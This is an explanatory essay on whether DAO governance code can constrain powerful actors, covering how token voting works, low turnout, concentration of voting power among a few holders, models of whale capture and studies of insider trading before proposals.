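# Can decentralized governance by code constrain powerful actors? The evidence from DAOs

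## What is a DAO, and what would it mean for its code to bind someone?

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a body whose members vote on what a set of computer programs will do with its assets. In most DAOs, votes come with tradable tokens, so members with more tokens have more votes. When a proposal passes, the programs can carry it out without the consent of any director or clerk. Hassan and De Filippi (2021), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, trace the idea to the "decentralized autonomous corporation", which cryptocurrency enthusiasts were discussing by 2013 as a company that would be "incorruptible" and run "without any human involvement". In practice, DAOs involve many people. They manage lending services, exchanges and naming systems, mostly on the Ethereum network. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, put the treasuries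 of the major DAOs at more than $8 billion, though typically only about 5% of circulating tokens are used in a vote.

Some people hope that institutions like DAOs could constrain actors who are far richer or more capable than everyone else, including the companies that build advanced AI and the AI agents themselves. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what and whom a DAO's code can bind.

### The parts

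A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what, with identical copies on many computers. New entries are added in batches called blocks. Operators called validators agree on which blocks to accept and reject any that break the rules. The record identifies an owner only by an address, a string of characters paired with a secret key. Anyone can create as many addresses as they like, and the record doesn't necessarily show that two of them belong to the same person. If users disagree about the rules or the record itself, some can continue with a changed version while others keep the old one, a split known as a fork.

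A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs as written, including any mistakes, and can hold and move assets. It has its own address and balance, and no person holds the key. Every computer that fully checks a block runs the contract code that the block's transactions call, and all must reach the same result. So if a lending contract allows loans only against collateral, a request without collateral fails, whoever sends it.

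A token is a small smart contract, consisting mainly of a table of balances and a rule for moving units between them. A governance token also gives its holder votes in a DAO, so people can buy and sell votes by trading the token. A whale is a holder with enough tokens to sway the outcome of a vote alone or nearly alone. Holders who do not want to study every proposal can assign their votes to a delegate, who casts them. They keep their tokens and can switch delegates later.

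A DAO can also give a small group of people certain powers through a multisig, a wallet that acts only when a set number of named key holders sign, say three out of five. Compound, a lending service on Ethereum whose voting system many other DAOs have copied, has a "community multisig". According to the governance platform Goverland, its signers could at first pause the service in an emergency, let chosen accounts submit proposals without the usual number of tokens, and cap borrowing. A later vote also gave them the power to cancel malicious proposals. That power lapses unless token holders renew it, as they did for another year with Compound's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025).

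An oracle is a service that supplies a smart contract with facts about the outside world, such as the price of gold or the winner of an election, which the contract cannot otherwise access. Those facts can be decided by a vote. Polymarket, a prediction market, sends disputes about whether an event took place to a network called UMA, whose token holders vote on the answer. *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that a small group of large token holders often determines the result.

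### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose a team of programmers wants a grant from a DAO's treasury, the pool of assets that voters can spend by passing a proposal. The steps below follow Governor Bravo, the voting contract that Compound used until 2025. Most major DAOs use a contract modeled on it.

Tokens carry votes only after their holder delegates them to an address, which may be the holder's own. To submit a proposal, an address needed 25,000 delegated COMP, Compound's token, or 0.25% of the ten million in existence. According to Compound's documentation, someone with only 100 COMP could lock them up and post a provisional proposal, which became a real one if it attracted delegations of 25,000 COMP.

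The proposal consists of instructions to smart contracts (at most ten under Governor Bravo) and a description in ordinary language. OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance* explains that a grant needs only one instruction, which makes the token contract transfer a given amount to the team's address. Only the instructions run. The description is for human readers, and the voting contract does not check that it matches the instructions.

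A two-day review period follows. Before 2021, voting opened one block after submission, which took only seconds. Compound (2021) explained that the change would give developers time to look for errors in the code and holders time to move tokens or delegations before the vote. When the review ends, the contract takes a balance snapshot, a record of token balances at a past block, and uses it to count votes. Anyone who acquires tokens afterwards can't use them to vote on that proposal, so a holder can't vote and then pass the same tokens to a friend to vote again.

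Voting lasted three days. To pass, the grant needed more votes for than against and a quorum, the minimum voting power that must take part or vote in favour. Compound's quorum was 400,000 votes in favour, or 4% of all COMP. OpenZeppelin, whose ready-made contracts are the usual successor to Compound's, gives 4% as the common setting. By default, its contracts count votes in favour and abstentions towards the quorum, but not votes against.

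A successful proposal then enters a timelock, a forced delay before execution, which at Compound lasted two days. The delay lets users who dislike the decision withdraw their money before it takes effect. Afterwards, any address can trigger execution, which moves the tokens. The contract that enforces the delay also has final control over the rest of the protocol, so a proposal cannot bypass the delay to reach the assets. The process took at least a week from submission to payment.

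Company shareholders have nothing quite like this. Han, Lee and Li (2025) point out in *A Review of DAO Governance* that a shareholder proposal is usually a request, which the board may decline even after it wins. Many DAO votes are closer to such requests than the design above suggests. Han and colleagues cite a figure that 96% of DAOs use Snapshot, a website where members vote without paying transaction fees. A Snapshot vote moves no assets, so someone the members trust, often the signers of a multisig, has to carry out the result.

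### "Code is law"

"Code is law" has become a slogan for what self-executing rules promise, but it began as a warning. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, the legal scholar Lessig (2000) argued that software already regulated life online, that programmers chose what it permitted, and that the public should have a say in that choice. He thought it dangerous to rely on code to guarantee freedom, because "the code is not fixed".

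Blockchain enthusiasts turned the phrase "code is law" into a promise. The supporters of Ethereum Classic make it most plainly. They kept the original Ethereum chain going in July 2016, after most users had accepted a fork that reversed the effects of a large theft from an early DAO. Ethereum Classic's *Code is Law* looks forward to "virtual jurisdictions" where a contract's code settles the outcome of every dealing on the chain. It contrasts these with existing legal systems and "the whims of the powerful", and offers no refunds to people who sign up to a badly written contract.

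Arvicco (2016) argues in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice* that if the users of a blockchain start reversing transactions they consider unjust, someone has to decide which ones count as theft, under what body of law, and with what right of appeal. Arvicco saw no good way to settle these questions, and thought that making a single exception without settling them would be even worse, because it would go to people with connections: "whose buddy do you need to be to get such exceptional treatment?" A rule that runs by itself needs no trusted official, and if nobody can waive it, powerful people can't get exceptions.

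This is a good argument against favouritism in applying a rule, but it does not address who writes the rule or whom the rule favours when everyone obeys it. A contract that gives one vote per token applies the same rule to everyone, and it gives a holder of a million tokens a million votes. The contract's finality also depends on people, because it is unstoppable only while validators and users keep running the chain that contains it. In 2016, most of Ethereum's validators and users stopped doing so.

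### Three things that "binding" can mean

In the strictest sense, code binds people by limiting what anyone can do with assets that the code holds. For example, the signers of Compound's emergency pause multisig can switch off new deposits, borrowing, transfers and liquidations, but the contract does not let them switch these back on or stop users from withdrawing deposits or repaying loans. Even someone who bribed every signer could not use the pause to take a depositor's money.

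A DAO also binds its members to the results of votes, and a vote can change the code. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, treat current token holders' ability to amend the governance contract as a defining feature of a DAO. Compound's holders have used this power repeatedly. They lengthened the review period in 2021, lowered the threshold for submitting proposals in 2022 (*Lower Proposal Threshold to 25K COMP*), and replaced the whole voting contract with ScopeLift's *Compound Governor Contracts Upgrade* (2025). Under the new contract, a vote can set the submission threshold, the review period and the voting period "without min and max bounds", and can also change the quorum. New tokens can dilute a member's share of the votes, and 19 of the 48 large DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined had no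 limit of any kind on creating them.

DAOs allow these changes because programs have bugs and markets change, but the power to amend can also undo the limits on assets. In an invented example, a DAO has 10,000 tokens, a quorum of 400 votes in favour and a treasury of 1,000 ether, Ethereum's currency. Its treasury contract pays no address more than 10 ether a month. Mara, who holds 600 tokens, tries to withdraw 11 ether in a month, and the transaction fails, as it would for anyone. She then proposes a new treasury contract without the monthly limit. Most holders are not paying attention. Opponents cast 350 votes, Mara casts her 600, and the new contract takes effect after the timelock. Her next proposal, to send the 1,000 ether to her own address, passes by the same margin. Every contract has run as written, and Mara has emptied the treasury in a few weeks with 6% of the tokens.

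The monthly limit bound Mara only until she used her votes to delete it. The DAO's founders could have prevented this by leaving out any means of amendment. The limit would then have bound everyone, but any mistake in it would also have been permanent. Most practical remedies make amendment slower or harder without ruling it out.

Code cannot control conduct outside the blockchain. A contract can withhold the programmers' grant until they deliver, but it cannot make them write the software. It can also hold a deposit from them and confiscate it if an oracle reports a breach, but the penalty cannot exceed the deposit, and enforcement is no more reliable than the oracle. Even work in a DAO's own field can happen outside its control. Han and colleagues report that Uniswap, a large exchange, has a DAO, but the company Uniswap Labs was the main developer of major upgrades such as Uniswap V3, and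 the DAO neither proposed nor voted on them.

Advocates of "code is law" concede that code governs only what happens on the chain. Arvicco compares the phrase to the law of gravity, which ensures that a piano pushed out of a window will fall but doesn't determine whether the push was legal. Arvicco refers people to the courts for everything off the chain.

### Constraint and capture

Mara's raid is a case of capture, which means that one actor or a small group uses an institution's own rules for its own ends, against the other members. Han and colleagues see the danger as built into tradable votes, since a whale can buy enough of them on the open market to make a short-term gain at the expense of smaller holders. A thief who exploits a bug in a lending contract has not committed capture, because the voting rules played no part. A majority that outvotes a minority in an honest disagreement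 has not committed it either. Concentrated voting power makes capture possible, but it takes more evidence to show that capture occurred. Some cases will be doubtful, such as a founder who votes for a large salary for themselves and may well deserve it.

The stronger party may have an advantage in resources or in capability. With more resources, it can buy more tokens. Bennett and colleagues report that in November 2023 someone accumulated the tokens of a DAO called Indexed Finance to seize control of its timelock, and the members burned their own treasury in defence. A more capable party is better at reading code, finding flaws, planning or persuading. In May 2023, an attacker targeted Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments, by submitting a proposal that looked like a copy of an earlier one but contained a hidden self-destruct routine. Raising the price of votes would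 have helped Indexed Finance, but it does much less for voters who approve a program they have misread.

Evidence of capture would be a proposal that passed on the votes of one or a few holders and moved assets or rights to them, at the expense of members who opposed it or did not understand it. Rule changes that shut rivals out of later votes would also count. Evidence of constraint is harder to find. The best kind would be a case where a powerful actor stood to gain, tried, and failed because the rules made success impossible or too expensive. If nobody has attacked a DAO, it helps to compare the cost of control, which is what an actor must spend to get enough votes to pass a proposal, with the value at stake, which is the assets that a passed proposal can reach. If control costs more than it would bring in, the absence of attacks can be credited partly to the DAO's design. If control is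 cheap, the absence may be due to luck or fear of prosecution.

When someone tries to take a DAO's treasury and fails, it matters who or what stopped them. The treasury may survive because a timelock gave small holders time to withdraw, or because a handful of multisig signers cancelled the proposal. Both outcomes protect the members, but the second relies on trusted people using their discretion, which "code is law" was supposed to make unnecessary.

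## How many token holders vote, and how few decide?

Mara could take over the invented DAO with 6% of the tokens because holders of only 9.5% of the tokens voted. Turnout is often lower in real DAOs. In the median DAO in *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), the votes cast on recent proposals came to 4.3% of all governance tokens. Three or four addresses often hold a majority of the tokens used to vote.

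### Five turnout figures for one vote

In a national election, turnout is the share of eligible people who vote. In a DAO, votes come with tokens, and nobody knows how many people hold those tokens. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to count tokens or addresses, and what total to divide by.

*Blockchain Governance* (Falk, Pathan and colleagues, 2024) covers the votes cast up to December 2022 in four large DAOs: Compound, Uniswap, the lending service Aave, and Lido, which places its customers' ether with Ethereum's validators. On the average Compound proposal, 72 addresses voted, casting 7.7% of all COMP, or about 770,000 tokens. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (Messias, Pahari and colleagues, 2023) reports how many addresses held COMP in November 2022 and how much of it carried votes. Combined, the two datasets give five turnout figures for the same average vote.

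| What is counted | Out of | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 million COMP in existence | 7.7% |
| Tokens | 7.3 million COMP in circulation | 10.5% |
| Tokens | 2.7 million COMP delegated | 28% |
| Addresses | 4,186 delegates | 1.7% |
| Addresses | 210,573 holders | 0.03% |

Turnout looks highest when it is measured as a share of delegated tokens. Messias and colleagues measured it this way for each proposal and found an average of 33%. But this measure leaves out everyone who never delegated, and at Compound those people held about 63% of circulating tokens. The measure is even more misleading for Ampleforth, a cryptocurrency project. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) covers 21 DAOs up to January 2023 and reports the highest turnout at Ampleforth, with 77% of delegated votes. But Ampleforth's holders had delegated only 5% of circulating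 tokens, so that turnout amounts to less than 4% of circulating tokens. The 5% figure comes from *Who to regulate?* (Born, Gati and colleagues), a working paper that the European Central Bank published in March 2026 with data from 2022 and 2023.

Falk and colleagues found that average turnout, as a share of the total token supply, was 3.2% at Aave, 4.6% at Uniswap, 5.6% at Lido and 7.7% at Compound. The total supply includes tokens in treasuries and tokens awaiting release, which generally could not vote, so turnout among circulating tokens was higher. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) reports that average turnout at Compound and Uniswap up to March 2022 was less than 10% of all tokens and less than 15% of circulating ones. At that turnout, 7.5% of the circulating tokens would have been enough to win an average vote.

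A DAO with fewer voting addresses can have a larger share of its tokens voted. At Lido, an average of 6.5 addresses voted on each proposal, and they cast a larger share of the tokens than Uniswap's 773 did. Across 50 DAOs, *Systematizing DAO Governance* reports that the median share of registered delegates who vote is 3.2%. The mean is 8.3%, because a few DAOs have much higher participation.

### How few voters make a majority

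To find out how many voters could have settled a proposal, line them up from largest to smallest and add up their votes until the sum reaches half of all votes cast. Falk and colleagues call the voters counted by then the "minimal quorum", which is unrelated to the quorum a proposal needs in order to pass. If *n* voters have *w*₁ ≥ *w*₂ ≥ … ≥ *w*ₙ votes, the size of this group is the smallest *t* for which

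*w*₁ + … + *w*ₜ ≥ ½ (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ).

Suppose seven voters cast 40, 25, 15, 10, 5, 3 and 2 votes. The total is 100 and the largest two have 65, so two voters are enough for a majority. Now suppose that another ten holders, with ten votes each, didn't vote. If their votes count as well, the total is 200, and it takes at least six addresses to hold more than half. The minimum number of addresses that hold a majority of all votes, used or unused, is called the Nakamoto coefficient, after the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. In this example, low turnout alone reduces the number needed for a majority from six to two.

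The earliest of these studies used the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of voters who together hold a majority. In March 2022, Fritsch and colleagues found that eight delegates held a majority of delegated votes at Compound, 11 at Uniswap and 18 at the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives addresses readable names. In January 2023, Feichtinger and colleagues found that fewer than ten delegates held a majority in 17 of their 21 DAOs, and three or fewer did in 12. The extreme case was Strike, a lending service where a single account had cast every vote since the first few proposals. It voted with 131,000 tokens, enough to meet the quorum of 130,000 alone.

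The numbers are smaller still when researchers count only the votes cast. Messias and colleagues found that half of the votes on 126 Compound proposals came from an average of 2.84 voters per proposal, and never from more than five. For half of the proposals that Compound executed, two voters were enough both to win and to reach the quorum. In the four DAOs that Falk and colleagues studied, the usual number was three or four. In *Control of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Appel and Grennan (2023) examined a much larger sample, 10,639 proposals in 151 DAOs, and concluded that a few entities, "often three or fewer", controlled most decisions.

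This measure shows who could impose a decision if voters disagreed, but it does not mean that three voters regularly overruled everyone else. The average Compound proposal received 89% of its votes in favour, and the median proposal 99.99%. Falk and colleagues attribute such margins to earlier informal polls, which filter out unpopular ideas before a binding vote. When nearly everyone agrees, the three largest voters have a majority, but so would many other combinations of voters. Fritsch and colleagues also found that large delegates seldom voted differently from small ones.

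Some of these voters are well known. Gauntlet, a firm that models financial risk for DAOs, belonged to the minimal quorum on 66 of Compound's 141 proposals. The investment firm Polychain Capital did so on 61, Compound's founder Robert Leshner on 53, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) on 44. At Aave, student blockchain clubs were among the deciding voters 30 times, using votes that others had delegated to them.

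### Addresses and people

These counts are all based on addresses, and one owner can have many. Most DAOs encourage this by letting an address delegate its tokens only as a single block, so a large holder who wants several delegates has to spread the tokens over several addresses. Fritsch and colleagues followed transfers of tokens between addresses and found groups that probably had a single controller, possibly a16z. Merging such addresses can only reduce the number needed for a majority, so the true number of deciders may be lower than three or four.

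Nobody can reliably merge the addresses that belong to the same owner, because most owners are anonymous. Messias and colleagues could name the owners of only 3.4% of the addresses that had voted at Compound, though they identified about half of the largest voters. Born and colleagues searched forums, social media and transaction records for the people behind the top voters at Aave, Ampleforth, Uniswap and MakerDAO, which issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar. They could not identify 37% of the top voters in the period up to December 2022 and 46% in the next five months.

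One address can also hold tokens for many people. Born and colleagues found that the 100 largest addresses held between 82% and 94% of each DAO's tokens in late 2022, and those shares had barely changed by May 2023. These figures exaggerate the power of a few owners because they include tokens held by projects and exchanges, and most of those tokens aren't used to vote. Uniswap's own addresses, including its treasury, held 43% of its tokens, and exchanges held 22% of Aave's, partly on behalf of customers.

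Even a correct list of owners would not show how many voters are independent. In *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that voters whose interests are closely aligned should count as one bloc. But voters can agree without having aligned interests. Messias and colleagues found that several of Compound's top voters voted very similarly and suggested that they might be coalitions, but 92% of all votes at Compound were in favour, so unconnected voters would have looked similar too. Delegates who receive their votes from the same holder can also vote independently of that holder. Falk and colleagues report that a16z had delegated over half of its votes at Compound and Uniswap and promised to leave them in place for at least six months, however the delegates voted. In February 2023, several of those delegates helped pass a Uniswap proposal that a16z opposed.

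### How safeguards shrink the electorate

Pahari and colleagues give the most detailed recent account of who can vote in DAOs. They chose the 48 DAOs on Ethereum with the largest treasuries as of May 2024, excluding those that were closed to the public or had held no vote for six months. They read the code of each DAO's contracts and took a census of its tokens on 1 September 2025. They set aside tokens in treasuries and tokens that staff or investors had not yet earned, so that votes nobody could cast would not count as abstentions. They call the rest outstanding tokens, which holders should be able to vote with. In 39 of the 48 DAOs, the ten largest voters had more than half of the voting power.

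Pahari and colleagues trace part of this concentration to measures that DAOs adopted for good reasons, most commonly registration. In 36 of the DAOs, tokens carry no votes until their holder registers an address, as Compound's holders do by delegating. Registration can keep treasury tokens and unearned tokens out of the vote, because a DAO can hold them in contracts that can't register. But it also excludes most of the people who are entitled to vote. In 32 of the 36 DAOs, holders had registered less than half of the outstanding tokens, and the average was 21%. Special rules explain the high figures in three of the four exceptions. Two register every holder automatically, and the insurance DAO Nexus Mutual requires people to prove their identity before they can own tokens. The lending DAO Goldfinch, which lets anyone own tokens but requires voters to prove their identity, had only 0.43% registered.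 In five DAOs, registration failed to keep unearned tokens out of the vote.

Pahari and colleagues found that many of the large unregistered addresses belonged to exchanges and lending services. Companies such as Binance and Coinbase hold tokens for their customers, much as a stockbroker holds shares, and on average they held over 10% of a DAO's outstanding tokens. Automated exchanges and lending contracts held another 3.5%, and many of those contracts have no function for registering. In 14 of the 36 DAOs with registration, exchanges and lending services held more tokens than were registered to vote.

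It isn't obvious who should vote with tokens that customers keep on an exchange. In 2022 Binance registered tokens to vote at Uniswap, then withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake. Members evidently regarded the tokens as the customers' property. Bankruptcy courts, however, have treated customers of failed crypto companies such as FTX as unsecured creditors who had in effect lent the companies their assets. Lido doesn't require tokens to be registered before voting, and Pahari and colleagues calculate that Binance, its largest holder, could determine the result of any vote there. They recommend letting exchanges pass votes on to customers in proportion to their holdings, which would require contracts that let one address delegate to many.

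Fifteen of the DAOs go further and require staking, where voters must lock up their tokens for a time. Someone who buys tokens to push through a harmful proposal then can't sell them before the price falls, and none of the DAOs with staking had suffered an attack of that kind. But staking also makes holders choose between voting and being free to sell. Most prefer to be free to sell, and in the median DAO with staking, holders had locked up only 27.4% of outstanding tokens.

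Long lock-ups have also led some holders to give up their votes while keeping the income. Curve, an exchange, pays a share of its profits to people who lock up its token, and pays most to those who lock it for the maximum of four years. A holder who wants the income without the wait can hand the tokens to a service called Convex, which locks them up, keeps renewing the lock, and keeps the votes. In return, the holder gets a substitute token that can be sold at any time and earns a share of the profits minus a fee. By September 2025 Convex had 53% of the voting power at Curve and 46% at Frax, and a similar service, Aura, had 65% at the exchange Balancer. Convex has token holders and votes of its own, so one person doesn't necessarily control its 53%, but the people who supplied the tokens get no say from them.

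Delegation, which was meant to remedy low turnout, increases the number of votes cast but concentrates them among fewer voters. In a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest recipients of delegated votes had a share at least five percentage points larger than that of the ten largest direct voters. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the gap was 19.5 points. The one exception was 0x, where an address can divide its votes among several delegates.

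In many DAOs, delegation has produced hardly any representation. Feichtinger and colleagues distinguished "community delegates" from delegates who get most of their votes from one holder, who may often be the delegate using another address. Community delegates had 56% of the votes at ENS in early 2023, but 6% at Uniswap and almost none at Compound. ENS had required people to name a delegate when they claimed the free tokens it gave to early users. As a result, about 60% of its holders took part in an average vote, directly or through a delegate. That share is unusually high for a DAO, but it counts holders rather than tokens. In Pahari and colleagues' data for September 2025, holders had registered at most about 11% of outstanding ENS tokens.

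### Why small holders stay away

For most small holders, voting costs more than it is worth. A vote recorded on Ethereum requires a transaction fee that does not depend on how many tokens the vote carries. At Compound, Messias and colleagues found that the median vote carried a tenth of a token and the median fee was $1.48. The average fee was $7.88, and one voter paid $294.

The benefit of voting is roughly the gain to all holders from the right decision, multiplied by the voter's share of the tokens and the chance that the vote changes the result. Suppose a proposal would make Compound's ten million tokens worth $1 million more in total. A holder of 100 tokens would gain $10. If that holder has a one in a thousand chance of changing the result, voting is worth one cent, but it requires a $1.48 fee and an evening of reading code. A fund with 300,000 tokens would gain $30,000, so with a one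 in five chance, its vote is worth $6,000 for the same fee. These numbers are invented, except for the fee, but they fit Fritsch and colleagues' observation that delegates with more tokens tend to vote more often. The more votes the largest holders have, the less reason everyone else has to vote, which concentrates decisions further.

Much of the concentration dates from the initial distribution of tokens. Uniswap gave about 40% to staff, investors and advisers, put 45% into its treasury and distributed 15% to people who had already used the exchange. Compound set aside 24% of its tokens for its shareholders, 22% for its founders and staff, and 42% for users, who would receive them gradually as rewards for lending and borrowing. By November 2022, Polychain, Bain Capital Ventures and a16z together had a third of all delegated COMP tokens, and the last two had been early investors in the company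 behind Compound. Users who receive tokens as a reward for borrowing may also have little interest in governing the service.

Voting on Snapshot removes the fee, but voters still have to read the proposals. Tchuente (2026), in *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance*, tried to find how many proposals are too many to read. For 136 DAOs, he counted the proposals and the addresses or entities that voted at least once in each quarter from the second quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2022. He estimated how the number of voters responded to the number of proposals by comparing each DAO with itself over time and allowing for changes that affected all DAOs in a given quarter. He let the slope of this relationship change at one number of proposals, and chose the number that best fitted the data.

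Up to about 9.4 proposals a quarter, a 10% increase in proposals was associated with roughly 11% more voters, but beyond that point with only about 6% more. Tchuente's measure of concentration, the sum of the squared vote shares, fell as DAOs became busier, then began to rise again at around 17 proposals a quarter. The share of the three largest voters followed a similar path, but its reversal could easily be due to chance.

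Tchuente presents these results as descriptive, and the position of the bend is very uncertain. When he repeated the estimate on resampled data, 95% of the results fell between about 2 and 34 proposals. A busy quarter may also have a bitter dispute, which would affect turnout for other reasons. Some of the pattern may be arithmetic. With more proposals in a quarter, each holder has more chances to vote at least once, and that effect must weaken as willing voters run out, whether or not anyone is overworked. The study makes fatigue a plausible cause of low turnout but doesn't show how much it matters compared with fees or the sense that voting is pointless.

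### The comparison with company shareholders

Fritsch and colleagues compare DAO turnout with a turnout of about 70% among shareholders of American companies. The gap is real, but measuring DAO turnout as a share of all tokens overstates it, because companies exclude treasury shares and shares that employees have yet to earn, which carry no votes. In the median DAO studied by Pahari and colleagues, only 79% of all tokens were outstanding. But excluding the other 21% would raise a turnout of 5% only to a little over 6%.

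Custody explains more of the difference, because people who own shares through a broker can usually vote them, while people who leave tokens on an exchange usually can't. High turnout at a company also doesn't mean that many people decide the outcome. Fritsch and colleagues liken Compound and Uniswap to shareholder meetings because a few large investors dominate both.

Shareholders and token holders also vote on different kinds of decisions. Shareholders typically meet once a year to elect directors and approve major decisions. Compound's holders faced a new proposal every seven days on average, and 60% of those that passed changed technical settings. In the four DAOs that Born and colleagues studied, half of the proposals concerned which assets to accept or risk settings, such as how much a customer may borrow against an asset. A company would leave such matters to its managers, and few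 of its shareholders would vote on them every week.

Low turnout is more dangerous in a DAO whose votes take effect automatically than in a company. If most shareholders don't vote, a company's directors still run the business and can reject a bad proposal. In such a DAO, the few holders who vote also have to do the directors' job, and an attacker only has to outvote them.

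## Do large holders and founders use their votes against the rest?

The few holders who decide most DAO votes usually own many tokens, so they lose the most if a decision ruins the project. That gives them a reason to govern well. But a large holder can also have interests outside the token, such as a contract with the DAO or a stake in a rival, and may gain more from those than it loses on its tokens.

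### When a whale gains by harming its own project

*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2026) models the conflict between one large token holder, or whale, and the many small users who own the rest of the tokens. A proposal would make the service less valuable for everyone but give the whale a private benefit, such as a payment from the treasury. All the users vote against it, so the whale needs half of all tokens to pass it. If the whale has fewer, it buys only the shortfall, because large purchases push up the price. The model assumes that the extra cost, beyond what the tokens are worth, grows with the square of the amount bought, so buying twice as many tokens quadruples that extra cost.

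The whale goes ahead only if

*B* > *θPy* + extra trading costs,

where *P* is the value of all the tokens without the proposal and *θ* is the fraction of that value that the proposal would destroy. A whale with a larger stake loses more on its own tokens, but it also has fewer left to buy.

Suppose the tokens are worth $100 million in total and the proposal would destroy 20% of that. Suppose also that buying a quarter of the tokens costs an extra $6.25 million, and buying half costs an extra $25 million. These invented numbers leave out the cost of selling the tokens afterwards, which the full model includes.

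| Whale's share at the start | Loss on its own tokens | Extra cost of buying up to half | Private benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $25 million | $25 million |
| 20% | $4 million | $9 million | $13 million |
| 40% | $8 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| 60% | $12 million | $0 | $12 million |
| 80% | $16 million | $0 | $16 million |

The most dangerous whale here has 40% of the tokens, because it is close to control but other people would bear most of the damage. In real DAOs, low turnout probably makes much smaller stakes dangerous, since a whale that can win a vote with little more than 10% of the tokens bears only about a tenth of the loss.

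According to the model, three things make such a raid less attractive. A more valuable service gives the whale more to lose. A thinly traded token costs more to accumulate and to sell. A lock-up leaves the whale less time to sell its tokens gradually. Han and colleagues prefer lock-ups to thin trading, because thin trading also makes it expensive for ordinary users to buy and sell. They add that good governance can reinforce itself, since users who expect fair treatment join, and their presence makes the service too valuable for the whale to damage. Bad governance can also reinforce itself, because users who expect a raid stay away, which leaves the whale with less to lose.

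### Do DAOs with concentrated votes grow more slowly?

Han and colleagues tested these predictions on 570 DAOs that voted on Snapshot between July 2020 and September 2024. They measured concentration by the sum of squared vote shares, which is 1 if a single voter casts every vote. The average was 0.32. They then measured how fast customers' deposits grew the following week, comparing each DAO with itself over time.

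Deposits grew more slowly after votes with higher concentration. The paper's main figure is a drop of 3.9 percentage points in weekly growth for an increase of one standard deviation in concentration, but this uses the slope of the estimated curve at zero concentration, where it is steepest. At average concentration, the same increase goes with a drop of about 2 points, which is still large given that the median DAO's deposits shrank by 0.5% a week. Estimated growth is lowest at a concentration of 0.67. Above that, higher concentration goes with faster growth, as the model predicts for large holders who would bear most of the damage themselves.

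Small voters may leave first when a project declines, which would raise concentration, so these findings don't show that whales caused the slow growth. To get closer to a cause, Han and colleagues used airdrops, in which a project gives away tokens to current or potential users. In the 138 DAOs that held an airdrop, concentration fell by about 0.07 afterwards. They predicted each DAO's concentration from its airdrop, size and token price, then repeated the test using those predictions instead of the actual figures.

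The study describes the results as similar, but the new curve turns upward at a concentration of only about 0.17. If the predictions have roughly the same average as the real figures, more concentration would go with faster growth in a typical DAO. Airdrops are also a poor substitute for an experiment, because projects use them to attract customers, which can raise growth regardless of how the votes are distributed. The study therefore supports a correlation between concentrated voting and slow growth, but offers only weak evidence that concentration causes slow growth.

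The evidence on what reduces the effect is also mixed. Concentration was associated with less harm in DAOs with larger deposits. Thin trading was associated with faster growth, but only in weeks when the three largest voters cast less than half of the votes. In the other weeks, about four-fifths of those tested, thin trading made no detectable difference.

DAOs whose voters had to stake or lock up tokens had weekly deposit growth 5.6 to 7.2 points higher than other DAOs. Some of that difference may be bookkeeping, since locked tokens can count as deposits. The number of users also grew 3.5 to 5.7 points faster, which bookkeeping can't explain. But DAOs often pay people to lock up tokens, and the payments alone may attract users.

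### Who buys tokens before a vote?

Individual whales' trades give some indication of what they were trying to do, which growth rates can't show. *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,988 of the most heavily voted proposals in 216 DAOs. "Blockvoters", each with more than 5% of the votes on a proposal, together cast about three-quarters of the votes. In publicly traded companies, shareholders who own at least 5% of the stock together hold an average of 39% of the votes.

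Cong and colleagues found that a DAO's largest voters and its "proposal managers" traded over 50% more than usual in the month before a proposal appeared. Proposal managers are the accounts with permission to run the DAO's page on Snapshot, and they probably belong to its core team. These traders might have wanted votes, which should lead them to buy before any important proposal, or they might have known that the proposal would raise the price, which should lead them to buy only before good news.

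The large voters bought more before proposals, whether or not the price rose afterwards. They made no significant short-term profit, which suggests that they wanted votes. Proposal managers tended to buy more only before proposals that were followed by a price rise. Relative to the market, their trades in the month before a proposal earned 9.5 percentage points more than their trades in the month after it. The gap was 18.5 points in the smallest DAOs and 15.8 points in DAOs without a public discussion forum, where outsiders find it harder to learn what is coming.

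People may buy a governance token for its votes or to trade on inside information, and the two motives are hard to tell apart, so Cong and colleagues also looked at the tokens Compound gives lenders as receipts for deposits. These carry no votes, but Compound's proposals can change their value. Voters' transactions in the affected receipts rose about 6.5-fold around six days before the public discussion of a proposal began. This makes inside information a more plausible explanation, although Cong and colleagues had no price data to show that the trades were profitable.

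Insider trading hurts the people who sell to the insiders, but it isn't capture in the strict sense, because insiders can profit from what they know without misusing a vote. Cong and colleagues argue that it still damages the DAO. When the cryptocurrency Luna crashed in May 2022, DAOs with heavy trading before proposals lost 18.9% more of their deposits than DAOs with little. For the collapse of the exchange FTX that November, Cong and colleagues report a difference of 4.6% in their introduction and 44.6% in their results. The crashes originated outside the DAOs, but heavy and light trading were not randomly assigned, and Cong and colleagues advise caution in drawing conclusions about causes.

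Last-minute purchases can also change which option wins. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues, 2023) recalculated the results of 8,116 proposals using the token balances that voters held on each of the 100 days before the vote, assuming that everyone would have voted the same way. The winning option changed at least once for 1,202 proposals (14.8%), and changes became much more frequent as the vote approached.

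Kitzler and colleagues describe this only as a pattern. Some voters may have bought tokens to swing the result, but others may have moved their own tokens out of an exchange or a lending service to vote, and both look the same in this calculation.

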